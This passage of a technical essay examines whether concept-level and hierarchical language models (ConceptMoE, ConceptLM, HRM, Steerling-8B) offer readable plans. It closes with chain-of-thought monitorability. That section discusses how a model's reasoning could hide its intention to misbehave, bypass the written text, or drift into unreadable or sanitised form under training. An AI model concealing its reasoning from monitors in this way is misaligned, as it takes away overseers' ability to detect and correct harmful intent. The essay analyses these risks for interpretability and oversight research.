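But the formula assumes that any disadvantage from compression shrinks toward zero as compute grows, which is the most important thing to test here. R multiplies one term by a constant factor and doesn't change the floor E₀ or any exponent, so the fit would imply this whatever the data showed. The fit used models of 274 to 833 million parameters and predicted their loss to within 0.05. That margin is small enough for choosing a layout, but it is several times larger than the differences in loss between ByteDance's next concept model and its baseline.

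### ConceptMoE and a fairer comparison

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on DLCM, soon criticised its comparison in *ConceptMoE* because matching compute had doubled the parameters. They avoided this by using mixture-of-experts models, where the computation saved by compression can be used to activate more of the model's blocks of weights, or to make its layers wider while holding fewer blocks. Total parameters and compute per token then both equal the baseline's, excluding the computation for comparing positions in attention, where ConceptMoE needs less.

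| Total parameters | Tests | Ordinary model | ConceptMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12B | Easier text tests | 35.6 | 36.4 |
| 24B | Easier text tests | 50.0 | 50.9 |
| 60B | Broader text tests | 33.5 | 34.4 |
| 60B | Long documents | 49.4 | 51.7 |
| 60B | Images and text | 53.6 | 54.2 |
| 90B, converted during training | Broader text tests | 40.9 | 41.3 |
| 90B, converted, with eight layers run twice | Broader text tests | 40.9 | 46.4 |

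The gains are small and consistent except in the last row, where the converted model gained 5.5 points. That model used part of its saved compute to pass text through eight of its layers a second time, which the ordinary model did not do. Without this loop the conversion gained 0.4 points, so most of the 5.5 probably comes from the added depth. A comparison with an ordinary model that had the same loop and fewer active experts would have shown whether it does.

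The 24-billion-parameter model has a slightly negative capability tax, with a training loss of 1.711 against the ordinary model's 1.717. If loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.06 and no floor, the ordinary model would need about 6 percent more compute to match that loss.

ConceptMoE also provides the best evidence that allocating compute unevenly accounts for some of the gain. Huang and colleagues trained one version that merged every two tokens regardless of content. It scored 34.2, below the 35.6 of a model with no merging, while a version with learned boundaries scored 36.4. Both merging versions compressed equally, so the 2.2-point difference between them comes from where the boundaries fell. However, a simpler boundary detector reached a lower training loss than the chosen one and still scored two points worse, and when design details change scores that much, a lead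 of 0.9 points isn't very secure.

More compression hurt performance. With a target of four tokens per concept, the setting DLCM used, the 24-billion-parameter model scored 47.7, well below the ordinary model. The largest drops were in reasoning and mathematics. Huang and colleagues recommend 1.5 to 2 tokens per concept.

The largest trained ConceptMoE model had 90 billion parameters. In speed tests that did not measure quality, a 300-billion-parameter design read long prompts up to 175 percent faster than the ordinary version and generated text up to 117 percent faster.

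### One model at several compression levels

*One Model, Multiple Compute Budgets* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) extended the design to a single model that can merge two, four or eight tokens on average, so that it can use more compute on a hard request and less on a small follow-up edit. At each level, the model scored 0.4 to 4.1 points higher than an ordinary mixture-of-experts model of similar compute, both before and after fine-tuning. On CodeChat, a test of multi-turn programming, a routing prompt set the level for each turn. The model scored 43.8 percent, against 37.9 for the largest ordinary model, with 41 percent fewer operations.

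Compression alone doesn't explain that result. A version trained only at two tokens per concept scored 33.9 on CodeChat, lower than the ordinary model, and used more operations. When Fu and colleagues trained the shared model on all three levels but kept to one level within each text, it scored 37.7. It reached 43.8 only when they mixed levels within the same text. During training, the shared model processes three compressed versions of every text, so its main layers handle an average of about 0.88 units per token of text, compared with 0.5 for a model fixed at two tokens per concept. If the baselines saw the same amount of text once, the shared model also used more training compute, and matching the two at inference doesn't correct for that.

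### ConceptLM predicts before it writes

ConceptLM is closer to a real planner, because it predicts a representation of the next few tokens before it writes them. It divides text into fixed groups of four tokens and averages the vectors in each group. It then splits each average into segments, each with its own codebook of 64 learned entries. For the coming group, the model predicts a weighted blend of entries in every segment. It adds this blend to the token vectors, and the remaining layers use the result to predict tokens. Training pushes the blend to match the true group's average.

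*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* reports that ConceptLM matches an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model with 63 percent of the parameters, about 950 million, or with 81 percent of the compute. The 950 million figure is interpolated between trained models of 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. All the models were trained on only eight billion tokens, about five per parameter for the largest, which is too little text for a large ordinary model to benefit much from its size.

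The paper presents ConceptLM as scaling better than ordinary models. Its perplexities (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) on OpenWebText, the training distribution, don't clearly support this:

| Baseline size | Ordinary | Ordinary plus two layers | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 22.04 | 21.22 | 20.56 |
| 355M | 17.97 | 17.67 | 16.81 |
| 774M | 16.01 | 15.89 | 15.20 |
| 1.5B | 14.99 | 14.94 | 14.40 |

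ConceptLM's lead in loss over the plain model falls from 0.070 at the smallest size to 0.040 at the largest. Part of that drop comes from the two layers ConceptLM adds, which matter more in a small network. Against models with two extra ordinary layers, the lead rises from 0.032 to 0.050 and then falls to 0.037, with no clear trend. In a second series, trained on 300 billion tokens, ConceptLM's perplexity was 18 percent lower than the ordinary model's at 70 million parameters but only 2 percent lower at 410 million. The second series looks much like Sutton's shrinking advantage, but it covers a small range of sizes and has no baseline with the extra layers.

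The test at eight billion parameters supports the same conclusion. Researchers added the concept layers to Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on 9.6 billion more tokens. The modified model averaged 47.6 on four benchmarks, 0.4 points above a version with two extra ordinary layers. But Llama trained on the same text with no new layers scored 47.5.

Most of ConceptLM's gains seem to come from its additional coarser layers, which add little compute, with a small contribution from something like planning four tokens ahead. When the researchers kept those layers in a 160-million-parameter model but removed the training terms that make them predict concepts, one measure of perplexity stayed at 12.64, the others got slightly worse, and average accuracy fell by less than a point.

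### A planner that turned out to be optional

Puzzles that don't involve language provide a cleaner test of whether a designated planner is responsible for a model's performance. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced HRM, a 27-million-parameter network that solves Sudoku, mazes and the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. HRM fills in the answer directly, without writing any text.

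The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has a fast module and a slow one, modelled loosely on the brain. The slow module is supposed to hold the abstract plan, and the fast one to work out the details. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) sets out the procedure. The fast module updates its state several times, each time using the puzzle, its own last state and the slow module's state, which stays fixed during these updates. The slow module then updates once from the fast module's final state, and the cycle starts again. After a fixed number of cycles, an output network reads the answer from the slow module's state. The whole pass can then repeat, refining the answer until a learned signal stops it.

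"Hierarchical Reasoning Model" reports that HRM, trained on about a thousand examples, scored 40.3 percent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, ahead of some much larger language models of the time. The paper presents this result as a challenge to the prevailing preference for non-hierarchical models.

In August 2025 the ARC Prize team, which runs the benchmark, found that HRM scored 32 percent on its private puzzles, then tested which parts of the model mattered. When the team replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about five points of HRM's without any tuning. The repeated passes mattered far more, since going from one pass to two added 13 points. Training only on the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles still gave 31 percent on the public set, compared with 41 percent for the full training data. Much of HRM's skill was therefore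 specific to the evaluation puzzles.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), an independent critique, removed the slow module. An eight-layer fast module alone performed about as well as the original pair of four-layer modules. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that later analyses attribute the gain more to recurrence (repeated use of the same layers) than to explicit hierarchy. The gain came from extra sequential computation, which the designers had presented as a planner.

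Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau then built the Tiny Recursive Model, which applies one small network repeatedly. With seven million parameters, it scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 (*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, 2026), so removing the hierarchy and three quarters of the parameters improved the score. It remains a narrow system. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested models on puzzles grouped by the concept they depend on. The Tiny Recursive Model solved 15 percent of the puzzles about above and below, while Gemma-4-31B, an open language model thousands of times larger, solved 75 percent.

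HRM's slow state isn't a readable plan either, because it shows the model's current answer but not the steps that will follow. The output network computes the answer from the slow state, so an inspector can apply that network after any cycle to see the current draft of the grid. Jolicoeur-Martineau drops the planning interpretation and treats the slow state as the current answer and the fast state as working memory. When decoded, the slow state gave a nearly complete Sudoku grid and the fast state gave nothing sensible.

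HRM has a module named as the planner and fewer parameters than many image classifiers, but to find out more about it, researchers still need the post-hoc interpretability tools they use on ordinary networks. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) applies probes and learned features to HRM's activations, and also copies or deletes activations to see what changes. It leaves out the copying and deleting for ARC-AGI, because the puzzles differ so much from one another that the effects are hard to interpret.

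### Cheap units are not readable ones

Hierarchy can probably survive because it makes models more efficient. ConceptMoE matches or slightly beats an ordinary model at equal parameters and compute, runs faster on long inputs, and can start from a partly trained model. If those results hold at larger sizes, a company would have a commercial reason to use it, whether or not it cared about safety. Sutton's argument wouldn't count much against ConceptMoE either, since the design mainly helps a model use its computation better.

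That reason does not protect readability, because efficiency and readability favor different unit sizes. The most efficient setting so far is 1.5 to 2 tokens per concept. At that size, a 300-token letter from the tenant would have 150 to 200 concepts, and "within fourteen days" might take two of them. An inspector wants units the size of a sentence or a paragraph, but ConceptMoE already lost accuracy at four tokens per concept.

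Smaller units might be acceptable if people could easily read them, but these designs provide no direct way to do so. The visible boundaries show how the model grouped the text and roughly where it used more computation, but not what the vectors mean. A Large Concept Model's vector decodes to a sentence, while the concept vectors in DLCM and ConceptMoE only have to help later layers predict tokens. The evaluations of both models, and of ConceptLM, measure accuracy, loss and speed, not whether a person can tell what a unit represents. ConceptLM's codebooks look more promising, since someone could collect the passages that activate each entry and try to name it. But the model blends up to 64 entries in each of a dozen or more segments, and naming single entries might not help much in interpreting the blend.

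These models also lack the bottleneck that makes a readable unit trustworthy. In all three, the final layers receive the token vectors along with the concepts, so a decision to mention the housing office could reach the text without passing through a concept. This bypass is useful because the token vectors carry the exact wording that averaging blurs. Removing it would probably reduce accuracy, and so would forcing each concept to match something a person can name, as Steerling-8B does with human-labelled topics. A 6 percent saving in compute could offset a little of that loss, but a developer who chose the hierarchy to save money has no reason to use the saving this way.

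## Steerling-8B: routing every prediction through named concepts

Before training Steerling-8B, Guide Labs compiled a library of 33,732 named topics and attributes and used it to label more than a trillion tokens of text. It then trained the model to express its predictions in terms of these concepts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report that this reduces performance by a small, fixed amount and that the model becomes easier to interpret as it grows. This is the most direct evidence so far that a model can have readable structure with little loss of performance.

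### A score that splits into concepts

Until its last step, Steerling-8B works much like an ordinary transformer. It turns the text into a hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers for each position. An ordinary model passes h straight to the output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Guide Labs puts a concept module in between, and the module rewrites h as a sum:

$$\bar{h} = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

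Kᵢ is a learned vector for one named concept, such as "formal complaint", and k is a number between 0 and 1 for how active that concept is. The second sum does the same for about 100,000 discovered concepts, which have no labels and get their meaning from training. The residual, ε, is everything not captured by the concepts.

The design builds on concept bottleneck models, classifiers from 2020 that predicted a set of named attributes and then predicted the answer from those attributes alone. Later versions for generating data added unlabelled concepts, because no fixed list of named concepts covers everything.

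The output layer only multiplies and adds, so a token's score splits in the same way. If W is the output layer's vector for token y, named concept i contributes

$$\phi_i(y) = k_i\,K_i^{\top} W_y$$

Suppose the model is choosing between "repair" and "refund" in the tenant's letter, and the vectors have two numbers instead of 4,096. Let W be (1, 0.5) for "repair" and (0.5, 1) for "refund". A named concept "heating" has the vector (2, 1) and an activation of 0.9, so it adds 0.9 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) = 2.25 to the score for "repair". With invented values for the other parts, the full account might look like this:

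| Part | "repair" | "refund" |
|---|---|---|
| "heating" (named) | 2.25 | 1.80 |
| "formal complaint" (named) | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| A discovered concept | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Residual | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Total | 3.50 | 3.25 |

"Repair" scores 0.25 higher than "refund", which makes it about 1.28 times as likely. The discovered concept makes the smallest contribution to the score for "repair", but without it "refund" would lead by 0.25. Someone who read only the named concepts would therefore miss the contribution that changed the outcome.

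### Where the names come from

Guide Labs built the library with a pipeline called Atlas. An open language model with 24 billion parameters tagged 44 million chunks of text, each roughly 150 to 250 tokens long. Atlas grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, discarded incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Nearly all of the resulting labels describe subject matter. About 80 describe tone, 38 describe references to demographic groups, and only eight cover what Guide Labs calls alignment-relevant categories. Guide Labs then trained a much smaller network to apply the labels and ran it on 11 billion chunks.

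People find many of these concepts meaningful. Madsen and colleagues showed annotators the most characteristic words for each of 100 concepts, but not the concept's name. In 55 percent of responses, the annotators said the words formed a recognisable concept. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, raters gave the machine-written names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and human-written names 3.50.

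The labels on the training text are rougher. An automatic judge rated their relevance at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. Guide Labs counts a 2, a weak or tangential connection, as a success.

### Four losses

Steerling-8B is a different kind of diffusion language model from Meta's. During training, it learns to fill in hidden tokens from the visible ones, and the first loss penalizes wrong guesses.

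A second loss teaches the model to recognise the named concepts. The labels apply to whole chunks, so training first combines a concept's activations at the hidden tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

$$P_c = 1 - \prod_{t}(1 - k_{c,t})$$

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens give a probability of 0.78, as do activations of 0.01 at each of 150 tokens. The loss compares this probability with the chunk's label, so it rewards finding the right topic but gives little signal about which words express it.

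The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to supply the part of h that the correct named concepts leave out. The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and discovered parts. Without it, the discovered concepts could duplicate the named ones and make the account harder to interpret.

For much of pretraining, the program also sometimes replaces the model's named activations with the true labels. This makes the model less likely to encode extra information in a concept, such as someone's gender in a concept labelled "sports".

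### Topics without an order

Like a plan, the concept activations can describe text that the model hasn't written yet. The model learns to predict them at hidden positions, so it predicts the topics of words it can't see. It starts each block of 64 tokens as blanks and first fills the position it is most confident about. An inspector could read the concepts at those blanks before the model writes any of the block. The concepts are therefore planning units in a weak sense, covering the next few dozen tokens. Guide Labs' examples explain text that the model has already written, so it is unclear how accurate such an early reading would be.

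The inspector would get a set of subjects, each with a strength. For the letter's third paragraph, these might be "home maintenance", "deadlines" and "formal tone". The set has no order, leaves out the fourteen-day figure, and contains no information about the next paragraph. The same labels would fit a paragraph that demands a repair and one that withdraws the demand.

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the library mostly describes the content of text segments. Steerling-8B therefore tests how much is lost by labeling a passage's subject. An explicit, ordered plan would need labels for intentions and sequence, which would probably be harder to produce and predict.

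### The residual leaves the bypass open

Guide Labs defines the residual as h minus the two concept sums, so the three parts add up to exactly h, as confirmed in an appendix to the technical report. Unless somebody edits a concept, the output layer receives the same vector as it would without the module. The split accounts exactly for the score but doesn't restrict what can reach the output.

Instead, training pushes the model to use the concepts. The second loss shapes h so that the named concepts are easy to detect, and training also randomly drops the residual at a rate of 10 percent, later raised to 30, so that the model can't depend on it too heavily.

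Madsen and colleagues also trained a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone and no residual, so every prediction had to come from the concepts. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, levelled off at about 31 percent, compared with 36 percent for the version with a residual. Guessing gives 25 percent, so removing the residual cut the lead over chance by nearly half. The version without a residual also had clearly worse loss from the start. They kept the residual because they didn't know how this gap would grow with scale.

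This seriously qualifies the claim that readable structure takes little away from capability. The design that loses little capability leaves an unreadable route open, and the strict version lost a lot at the only size where Guide Labs reports testing it this way.

Guide Labs' earlier account, from December 2025, was more favourable. It described a module with no residual in the sum, and reported that models with and without the module had almost overlapping accuracy curves. A later change may explain the difference. To save memory, the newer design confines the vectors of all the discovered concepts to 256 dimensions, while the hidden state in the 1.5-billion-parameter test had 2,304. The December account doesn't mention this compression. If the earlier module didn't use it, the discovered concepts, which are unlabelled, could have rebuilt nearly all of h in place of the residual, and the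 model would have lost little accuracy.

In February 2026 Guide Labs reported that removing the residual from the finished 8B model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The larger model may depend less on the residual. Multiple-choice tests are also fairly insensitive to small changes in a model's predictions, and the change in loss would be a stricter measure.

### How much of a prediction has a name

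Guide Labs measures how much of a prediction comes from concepts by adding the absolute values of the three contributions to a token's score and calculating the concepts' share of the total. In Steerling-8B, that share was 85 percent after pretraining, 88 percent after a second training stage with more maths and code, and 89 percent after instruction tuning.

This figure combines named and discovered concepts, and Madsen and colleagues don't give the split. In the "repair" example, the named concepts contribute 2.85, the discovered one 0.25 and the residual 0.40, so concepts account for 89 percent of the score. If the named and discovered contributions were swapped, that total would still be 89 percent, but named concepts would account for only 7 percent. The split therefore matters more than the published total to anyone who wants to inspect the model.

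A concept can also supply a large share of a token's score but have little influence on which token ranks first. "Heating" added 2.25 to the score for "repair" and 1.80 to the score for "refund", so it favoured "repair" by only 0.45, less than the discovered concept's 0.50. A better measure would compare how much each concept contributes to the difference between the leading tokens' scores.

Researchers can try to name the discovered concepts after training, and Guide Labs has done some of this. But that is post-hoc interpretability again.

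### What the scaling study measured

Madsen and colleagues compared ordinary next-token transformers and diffusion models, each with and without a concept module. The models had backbones of 10 million to 5 billion parameters and were all trained on the same source of web text. At each of several fixed compute budgets, the researchers varied model size to find the lowest loss, then fitted a curve through those losses.

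The paper describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets it lists span less. The ordinary models run from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 operations, a factor of 17, and the concept models from 10^19 to 3 × 10^20, a factor of 31. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10^22 operations.

| Family | Loss exponent | Fitted irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token, ordinary | −0.060 | 1.86 |
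| Next-token, with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion, ordinary | −0.053 | 2.66 |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 |

A more negative exponent means that loss falls faster as compute grows. Read literally, the table shows that concept models scale better than ordinary ones. With each tenfold increase in compute, their loss would improve by an extra 2 percent in the next-token family and an extra 4 percent in the diffusion family, and they would eventually overtake the ordinary models. The 90 percent intervals for the exponents don't overlap in either family.

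This isn't a fixed offset in loss. In its June announcement, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Guide Labs says that the concept models follow ordinary ones "with the same slope and a small constant gap". The full report instead describes the small, fixed offset as a change in the exponents. But if the exponents differ, the compute multiplier changes with scale, and here it would shift in the concept models' favour as they grew, which seems too good to be true.

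### Why the small models mislead

Madsen and colleagues don't believe that concept models scale faster either. They attribute the apparent difference to the concept library, which has the same 33,732 named concepts whatever the size of the model. The concept module accounts for 89 percent of all parameters in the smallest concept model, which has a backbone of about 10 million parameters, but only 4 percent at 8 billion.

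The smallest concept models therefore have an unusually large handicap, which shrinks as the backbone grows. A line fitted through all of them is too steep, because the shrinking handicap looks like faster learning.

Their formula for compute gives a rough estimate of this effect. The module takes up about two thirds of the computation in the smallest model, 24 percent with a 200-million-parameter backbone, 9 percent at 1.5 billion and 3 percent in Steerling-8B. If the best models at the lowest and highest budgets have backbones of about 200 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and the module's share of the compute is wasted, the next-token exponent would steepen by about 0.003. The observed change was 0.010 for next-token prediction and 0.019 for diffusion, so something else must contribute, perhaps the difficulty a small network has in learning to recognise 33,000 topics.

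So the fits can't show whether the gap settles at a constant or shrinks almost to nothing. The concept models might also have a slightly worse exponent, masked by the fading handicap. Enlarging the library along with the model, or leaving out the smallest sizes, would give a clearer answer.

### How large is the gap?

Madsen and colleagues plot the losses of the concept models against those of ordinary models but don't state the gap as a number. The exact size matters because even a gap of 5 percent can take more than twice the compute to close.

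The figure that Guide Labs quotes most often doesn't fill this gap, because it compares concept models only with each other. Researchers fitted a curve to the small concept models and used it to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, a difference of 0.11 nats, the unit of loss used throughout. This result is useful for planning a larger concept model. But the error is about 4 percent of the loss, which corresponds to about 1.8 times the compute if the loss has no floor and more if it has one, so the prediction is too coarse to reveal a capability tax of that size.

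The fitted floors don't help much either. The floor for ordinary diffusion models is 2.66, which would mean that no ordinary diffusion model of any size could beat Steerling-8B by more than 0.06 nats. I would not put weight on that, since the 90 percent interval for the floor reaches down to 1.95.

Comparing Steerling-8B with an ordinary 8B model trained on the same text with the same recipe would settle the question. Guide Labs doesn't report such a model, and its largest ordinary runs used about 1/760 of Steerling-8B's compute. Training one would take a lot of compute, since pretraining Steerling-8B took about 161,000 GPU-hours. But at the same efficiency, an ordinary model trained with the most compute used for any of the small concept models would take only about 700 GPU-hours, and a few such runs would show whether the gap is still changing at that level of compute.

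The December pairs came closer to a controlled test. Guide Labs trained models of three sizes in each family, with and without the module, on the same data. The loss curves were nearly parallel, with a modest constant penalty for the module. However, each pair shared a backbone, so the concept model had more parameters and used more computation. The module was also an earlier version.

### Benchmarks against other people's models

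Guide Labs has no twin of Steerling-8B to test it against, so it compares the model with other developers' models. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8. These averages are the basis for the claim that it comes within about 10 percent of peers trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

Steerling-8B scored higher on average than LLaMA2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3), which both used about twice its compute. It scored 15.7 points lower than OLMo 2 7B, which used about four times its compute. The most informative comparison is probably with LLaDA 8B, an ordinary diffusion language model that averaged 61.8 with about twice Steerling-8B's compute.

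The concept module may not have caused that ten-point gap. About 70 percent of it comes from two mathematics tests, and little more than 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens in Steerling-8B's pretraining were maths or code. The training schedule also hid too many tokens late in the run, and the model's MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak before the second stage of training reversed the drop. These mistakes are ordinary in a first large run, and they may make the design look worse than it is. Because of them, the benchmarks can't show how much the concepts themselves lower the scores.

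Instruction tuning widened the gap. On a different set of six tests, the tuned Steerling-8B averaged 33.6, which was 26 percent below the 45.4 average of the five tuned peers. LLaDA averaged 54.7. The 10 percent figure applies only to the base model, and most people use tuned models.

### The cost of the labels

The loss curves don't include the compute used to label the text. Madsen and colleagues give no total for it, but it can be roughly estimated. Running a network over text takes about two operations per parameter per token. The labelling network has about 0.6 billion parameters and processed 1.5 trillion tokens, so it used about 1.8 × 10^21 operations, or 2.4 percent of the compute used to train Steerling-8B. If each of the 44 million chunks in the tagging stage needed about 500 tokens, including instructions and answers, that stage would add another 1.4 percent.

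Labelling therefore probably used about 4 percent of the training compute, not counting failed attempts and staff time. The proportion should fall for larger models, because the labelling network doesn't have to grow with the model and developers can reuse labelled text. This is very little compared with the 100 to 1,000 times more compute that weight-sparse transformers need. Labels for intentions or the order of a plan might need a larger annotator and more human checking.

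### Does the model become easier to read?

Guide Labs' second claim is more surprising than the first. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that all four of its measures of interpretability improve with compute. More parameters mainly help the model detect the named concepts and separate them from the discovered ones. More text mainly helps the words that each concept promotes match its name. Researchers fitted one law to compute alone and another to parameters and tokens separately, then used both to predict Steerling-8B after its second stage of training:

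| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of named and discovered parts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concepts' share of scores | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's words and its name, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs says the overlap came out better than predicted, which is true of the first law's prediction. But the second law explained the small models much better, and by its prediction the overlap was two and a half times too high. The overlap rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning, while the bottom two measures improved slightly.

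The concept loss is less informative than it seems because it averages over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. In a test on held-out text, the labelling network assigned about eight concepts per chunk. At that rate, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would have a loss of about 0.0023, the same value Guide Labs lists for a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens.

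A more informative test measures how often the model ranks a chunk that has a concept above one that lacks it. Steerling-8B did this 96.2 percent of the time, so it clearly recognises many of the concepts. But when Guide Labs ran a test of this kind across model sizes in December 2025, the results were flat, so there is better evidence that detection survives scaling than that it improves.

The match between words and names is easier to interpret. An automatic judge rates how well the tokens that a concept promotes most fit its label. A score of 3.77 means that most concepts promote tokens that roughly fit their names, with some noise. This measure rose with scale among the small models, and no loss directly trains it before the second stage, so it is probably the best support for the company's claim.

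### Do the concepts control the text?

A forum post about Steerling-8B on GreaterWrong raises a different worry, that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Active concepts do have some effect, because each one adds its term to every score. But the earlier layers may have already determined the decision, and the concept may only describe it.

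Steering tests this by adding a concept's vector to the hidden states and checking whether the text changes. Madsen and colleagues tried it on 72 concepts with a late pretraining checkpoint, and an automatic judge rated the results from 0 to 2. Steered text scored 1.07 for expressing the concept and 0.97 for quality, while text produced by asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 for expressing it and 1.59 for quality. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered.

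Guide Labs then added short phases of training that rewarded the model for responding to an added concept. The concept score rose to 1.25 and the quality score to 1.06, and a smaller comparison showed almost no loss of capability from these phases. Steering now works reasonably well, but the model had to learn it separately because having a named concept in the final sum was not enough to give an overseer reliable control.

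All of these measurements come from Guide Labs, the company that built the model. In June 2026 it launched Clarity, a product that serves Steerling-8B to users, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that readable models are competitive. No independent evaluation seems to have appeared. The company has released the model's weights, so outsiders can measure the split between named and discovered concepts and check whether the concepts at a block's blanks predict what the model goes on to write.

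## Written chains of thought: a readable plan that developers already use

Guide Labs needed a library of labels and a special module to make Steerling-8B's concepts readable. Without either, the leading commercial models produce something easier to read. They write out their reasoning before they answer, in more or less ordinary words and sometimes for thousands of tokens. For the tenant's letter, such a model might first write that a fourteen-day deadline will look unreasonable unless the landlord has just read about the two ignored requests. It might then decide to put those requests in the second paragraph and mention the housing office last.

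The written chain of thought is the only readable planning structure in wide commercial use. Developers adopted it because models solve harder problems when they write down their steps, not so that people could inspect the models.

### Why models write their steps down

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on the results of the one below. A model with 80 layers has 80 sequential steps to choose its next token, however hard the question is. If it writes an intermediate result as a token, it can read that token as input and use all 80 layers again. After 1,000 written tokens, a single line of reasoning could have passed through up to 80,000 layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows more precisely that a transformer's depth limits how many computations it can do in sequence without written steps, and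 that T written steps raise the limit to T.

The tokens also serve as a memory. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) treats each one as a kind of recurrent state that the model can read later. The same paper proves that a few steps add little. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length (about ten steps for 1,000 tokens), then under standard assumptions a transformer still can't decide in general whether a route connects two places on a map of one-way streets. Long reasoning therefore matters, as it did in Xu and colleagues' road puzzles.

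At first, users got these steps by asking for them in the prompt. From 2024 on, developers used reinforcement learning to train models to produce them. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. The model can learn to try a second method or recheck its arithmetic if that helps, without anyone specifying those steps. Developers have settled firmly on this route. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* shows that open models have gained hardly any depth in recent years, and that developers have added sequential computation by having models write more.

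The readability of written chains of thought is a by-product of how models are trained and produce text. Pretraining teaches a model to predict human text, so it uses words roughly as people do when reinforcement learning begins. The steps must also be written in tokens. Training can shift a vector slightly in any direction that helps the next layer, but it can only replace a token with a different one. That probably leaves the text fewer ways to drift from its usual meaning.

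### A useful property that could disappear

In July 2025, 41 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that readable chains of thought were a by-product worth protecting. The paper gave two reasons why a program that reads the reasoning might notice a model's intention to misbehave. On hard tasks the model has to write its reasoning down, because information in an ordinary transformer only moves up through the layers and can return to the lower ones only through written tokens. On easier tasks the model often writes down its intentions even though it doesn't need to.

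Text is therefore a bottleneck for long computations, while the concepts in Steerling-8B and DLCM are not. A plan short enough to fit into one pass through the layers can still bypass the text. Korbak and colleagues accept this and leave open whether the most serious harms require long reasoning. They also point out that the text might contain only the innocent part of the reasoning.

Reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer helps in one respect, because it doesn't directly push the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers.

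But the same training could eventually make the text unreadable. Before reasoning models, developers trained models almost entirely on text that people had written or judged. A program that checks answers rewards correct ones whether or not anyone can follow the working, and in some earlier experiments models trained on outcomes drifted away from legible English. Korbak and colleagues worry about how legibility will change as developers put more compute into outcome-based training.

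Developers could also spoil the text by rewarding reasoning for being short, inoffensive or apparently valid, because the model may learn to write such reasoning without changing how it reaches its decisions. Training that polishes the answers may indirectly polish the reasoning, since the same weights write both. A company that shows the reasoning to its users also has legal and reputational reasons to clean it up. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation about showing it. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, declines to recommend publication, so that outside pressure doesn't lead developers to sanitise the text.

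The last danger is architectural. A model that reasons in vectors might not need to write any of its thoughts down.

Because of these worries, Korbak and colleagues advise developers to measure how readable the reasoning is, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and consider them when deciding what to train or release. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint if readability fell during training. They also advise developers who release a model with an unreadable architecture to document that decision. But if rewarding good reasoning made a model much safer and only slightly less readable, they think a developer could reasonably accept the tradeoff.

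Simple measurements of readability are fairly easy to make. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model grade the text for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A text could score well on both without showing how the model decided. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add a training stage that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the model's output. This helped in three models whose reasoning other training had made less informative, so some of the damage may be reversible.

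### The monitorability tax

Developers can also get more readable reasoning without changing a model's design, by running a smaller model for longer. When a small model matches a larger one on some task, it often does so by writing more, so an overseer can see more of its work. The extra inference compute this takes is called the monitorability tax.

A model does about two operations per active parameter for each token. If a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, it uses 4 × 10^14 operations. A model with 20 billion active parameters that needs 15,000 tokens uses 6 × 10^14, so the tax is 50 percent. If the smaller model needed only 8,000 tokens, it would use 20 percent fewer operations than the larger one, and the tax would be negative. In both cases, a user of the smaller model waits for many more tokens, although each one arrives sooner.

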